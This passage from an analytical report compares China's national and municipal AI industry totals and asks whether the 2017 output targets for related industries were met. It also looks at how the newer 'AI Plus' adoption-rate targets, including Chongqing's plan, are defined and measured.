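Cities also publish totals, which are hard to reconcile with the national one. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan, up more than 30%. That would be 43% to 46% of CAICT's national total. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) sets a goal of the same size for 2026.

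If Beijing needs to match the 2025 national growth rate of 40% to reach its target, its industry was worth about 393 billion yuan in 2025. The two cities together would then have had about 943 billion, roughly three quarters of even the higher estimate of the national total. That leaves about 330 billion for the rest of China, including Guangdong, the home of Huawei and Tencent. If Beijing plans to grow more slowly, its 2025 figure was higher and even less is left. Such a lopsided split is hard to believe, even though CAICT finds that more than 80% of the industry is in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong.

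Shanghai has probably used a broader definition for years. Its *上海市人工智能产业发展“十四五”规划* (2021) set a target of 400 billion yuan for 2025, the same as the State Council's target for the whole country, and counted only firms above a certain size. The plan called for growth of at least 12% a year. At exactly that rate, Shanghai would have started from about 227 billion yuan in 2020, more than iResearch's estimate for all of China that year.

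Local officials have an interest in reporting a large number for an industry they promote, and a company with offices in two cities may be counted in both totals, so the mismatch doesn't show that CAICT's national figure is too low. It does suggest that CAICT didn't use the broadest definition available, since a national total using Shanghai's definition would almost certainly be higher.

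## Were the targets for related industries met, and what targets apply now?

No official body appears to have published a national total for related industries, so official figures don't show whether China reached its targets of 1 trillion yuan in 2020 and 5 trillion in 2025. A private estimate from iResearch falls well short of both targets, but it uses a narrow definition. With a broad enough definition, the total would easily exceed them.

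The 2030 target of 10 trillion yuan is still in use. The head of China's planning ministry repeated it in March 2026, again without specifying what counts toward it. The State Council's August 2025 AI policy instead sets targets for how widely people or businesses use AI.

### What customers buy alongside AI

MIIT and CAICT both announced totals for 2025, but neither seems to have given a figure for related industries. The statistical method that Zhu and colleagues tested in one province also covers only the core industry.

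iResearch did try to measure the business that AI stimulates, in the same January 2022 report as its core estimates. It put this business at 568.7 billion yuan in 2020, or 57% of that year's target. For 2025 it forecast 1.74 trillion, only 35% of the target. On its figures, related industries would have passed 1 trillion yuan in 2023, three years late.

iResearch counts the hardware, software and services that customers have to buy to use a core AI product as stimulated business. For example, if a bank buys a data platform with a machine-learning module, the module belongs to the core industry and the rest of the platform is stimulated business. The bank's income from lending doesn't count, even if the software helps it choose borrowers. For machine learning alone, iResearch put the core products at 22.4 billion yuan in 2020 and the accompanying purchases at 146.8 billion.

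iResearch's definition is probably narrower than what the planners meant. In its figures for 2019 to 2026, stimulated business is 3.3 to 3.9 times the size of the core industry, while the 2017 targets put related industries at 6.7 times the core in 2020 and 12.5 times in 2025. Even applied to MIIT's larger core total of 1.2 trillion yuan, iResearch's 2025 ratio gives about 4.3 trillion, which is below the 2025 target. That estimate is probably too high, because CAICT's broader core total may already include some of the equipment that iResearch counts as accompanying purchases.

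In the same report, iResearch also assumed that AI could reduce losses and expand capacity by an amount worth 1.6% of China's 110 trillion yuan economy in 2021, or about 1.76 trillion yuan. That is more than twice its estimate of accompanying purchases for the same year. Because the 1.6% is an assumption, the result can't show that China met a target. But at the same rate, the gain for 2020 would have been about 1.6 trillion yuan, well above the target, whereas the firm's other estimate was 43% below it.

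### How much of a car is due to AI?

Purchases are relatively easy to count by adding up sales, but it is much harder to say how much of the buyer's own output is due to AI. Suppose a car plant sells 10 billion yuan of cars a year and installs an AI inspection system that saves it 100 million yuan in scrapped parts. The plant could add either its 10 billion yuan of sales or the 100 million yuan of savings to the total for related industries. Even the smaller figure requires an estimate of how much the plant would have scrapped without the system, which is difficult because it may also have replaced its machines or changed suppliers that year.

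Chongqing, a large industrial municipality in south-west China, shows how much this choice matters. A consultation draft from the city's Development and Reform Commission, *重庆市“十五五”“人工智能+”发展规划（2026-2030年）*, puts Chongqing's core AI and related industries together at more than 200 billion yuan, and the annual output of its smart, connected electric-vehicle cluster at more than 800 billion. The commission must therefore have left most of the vehicles' value out of the AI total. Including the whole cluster would have made that total at least four times as large, and the cluster alone would have supplied 16% of the national target for 2025.

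The draft puts the city's core industry at 21.1 billion yuan in 2025, which leaves about 179 billion for related industries, or 8.5 times the core. If that ratio held nationally, related industries would have reached about 10 trillion yuan in 2025 using MIIT's core total, but only about 4.1 trillion using iResearch's forecast. One city's ratio is a poor guide to the country, especially when that city makes so many cars. But the calculation shows that the choice of core total alone could decide whether the target was met.

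CAICT could attempt an official estimate for AI, as it has for digital technology as a whole, though the result would depend heavily on its assumptions. It put China's digital economy at 39.2 trillion yuan in 2020, or 38.6% of GDP. According to the CAICT figures that iResearch reproduces, about 81% of this came from the digitalisation of traditional industries, and the rest from the digital industry itself.

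### Could a wide definition reach 10 trillion yuan?

Official figures for the digital economy show how easily a broad category can reach trillions of yuan. The National Bureau of Statistics of China reported that the core digital economy produced 14.09 trillion yuan of value added in 2024. Digital technology applications, the largest of its four groups, accounted for 6.19 trillion, and the manufacture of digital products accounted for 4.81 trillion. The first group alone exceeds the 2025 target for related industries, and the two together exceed the 2030 target.

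These figures can't be compared directly with the targets, which are probably for revenue or gross output. Revenue also includes the cost of bought-in parts and services, so the core digital economy's revenue must be well above 14.09 trillion yuan. If it were three times as high, classifying about 12% of it as related to AI would be enough to reach 5 trillion.

The comparison therefore probably understates how easy the targets are to reach with a wide definition. It doesn't show that China reached them, because the bureau doesn't say how much of the digital economy is related to AI. The bureau's category also leaves out most farming and ordinary manufacturing, which the 2017 plan expected AI to change.

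CCID's figure of 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025 is closer to what the targets describe, because it measures revenue. CCID presents it as a total for *core* industries, but the category is broad enough to include much of what the planners probably meant by related industries. If it is read as a total for core and related industries together, it is 12% below the combined 2025 target of 5.4 trillion yuan. CCID did not design its count for this comparison, so a gap of that size is weak evidence of whether the target was met.

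### The 10 trillion yuan target returns

On 6 March 2026, Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, which helped draft the 2017 plan, said that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by the end of the 15th Five-Year Plan period (2026–2030). Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026) and CGTN's *China's AI-related industries will grow to over 10 trillion yuan* (2026) both attribute the figure to Zheng's remarks at a press conference during the annual session of the national legislature, not to the text of the five-year plan. CGTN's conversion to "$1.4 billion" is a misprint for $1.4 trillion.

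The amount and the deadline match the 2017 target, so Zheng was probably restating it. But "AI-related industries" could include the core industry, in which case the new goal would be slightly lower than the two 2017 targets for 2030, which add up to 11 trillion yuan.

According to CGTN, Zheng forecast that these industries will "grow to" 10 trillion yuan, which suggests that he thinks they are still smaller than that. Neither report gives a starting figure. Reaching 10 trillion by 2030 would take about 16% growth a year from CCID's figure of 4.77 trillion yuan for 2025, but about 42% from iResearch's forecast of 1.74 trillion.

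### From yuan to adoption rates

In August 2025 the State Council issued policy guidelines usually called the "AI Plus" opinions, which promote AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), as the guidelines are titled in the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sets adoption targets for new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The devices it promotes include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables.

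For the industry's size, the opinions say only that the core industries of the intelligent economy should be growing rapidly by 2027. By 2030 the intelligent economy should be a major source of China's growth.

An adoption rate measures how widely AI has spread, which can change differently from revenue. If a company gives away an AI assistant and millions of people start using it, adoption rises but the company may earn almost nothing. Exports of Chinese robots add to the industry's revenue but not to the number of robots in Chinese factories. A price war can increase the number of users while total sales fall. Adoption is arguably the better measure for a policy meant to bring AI into ordinary work and life.

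But it is unclear what the 70% is a percentage of. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reads it as a share of people in China. *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society* (Lin, 2025) applies it to AI applications in the six priority fields, though it is hard to see what 70% adoption would mean in one of them, global cooperation. The government's English summary of the State Council document refers to a "penetration rate", which doesn't settle the question.

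The Chinese text is even vaguer than the Georgetown translation, which leaves out the word *deng* (等, "and so on"). The State Council wrote of the adoption rate of applications *such as* new-generation smart devices and agents, so an official could count other kinds of AI application as well. The opinions also use a single rate for devices and agents without explaining how to combine them.

Owning a device is also different from using the AI in it. If 80 out of 100 people have a phone with a built-in AI assistant and 30 of them use it, adoption is above the 2027 target when measured by ownership but less than half the target when measured by use. A third measure, the share of new phones sold with an assistant, could reach 90% years before most people had replaced their old phones.

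MIIT minister Li Lecheng said that more than 30% of manufacturers above a certain size used AI by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua. This figure covers a clear group of companies, but one that has tried AI on a single production line might count the same as one that uses it to run its whole factory. The figure can serve as a baseline for the 70% target only if that target also refers to companies, and the State Council didn't say that it does.

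### Chongqing sets both kinds of target

Chongqing has adopted the 90% target and added one in yuan. The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), issued on 31 July, calls for the city's core intelligent-economy industries to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030 and for adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications to exceed 90%. The local government labels both targets "anticipatory". Only two of the plan's 13 indicators are binding, both on AI safety: a limit on illegal content in training data and a minimum pass rate for model outputs.

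The consultation draft, which was probably an earlier version of this plan, measured the industry differently:

| Indicator | Draft: 2025 | Draft: 2030 target | Final plan: 2025 | Final plan: 2030 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry | 21.1 billion yuan | 50 billion yuan | not used | not used |
| Core intelligent economy | about 2% of GDP (value added) | 4% of GDP (value added) | blank | over 250 billion yuan |
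| AI companies | 89 | 200 | 392 | 1,000 |
| Adoption of AI devices, agents and similar applications | blank | over 90% | blank | over 90% |

The final plan lists more than four times as many AI companies for 2025 as the draft. The year was already over, so city officials must have added the 300 companies by changing what they counted or finding companies they had missed. The industry target also rose fivefold, from 50 billion to 250 billion yuan, but much of that increase probably comes from measuring the broader core intelligent economy instead of the core AI industry.

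The draft set a target for value added, which could be compared directly with the city's GDP. The final plan instead sets a target for "industry scale", a vague term the State Council used in 2017. It gives no 2025 figure for either the core intelligent economy or adoption, so nobody can calculate how much either has to grow. The city has yet to complete a statistical system for the intelligent economy and, under the plan, will develop it in line with national arrangements.
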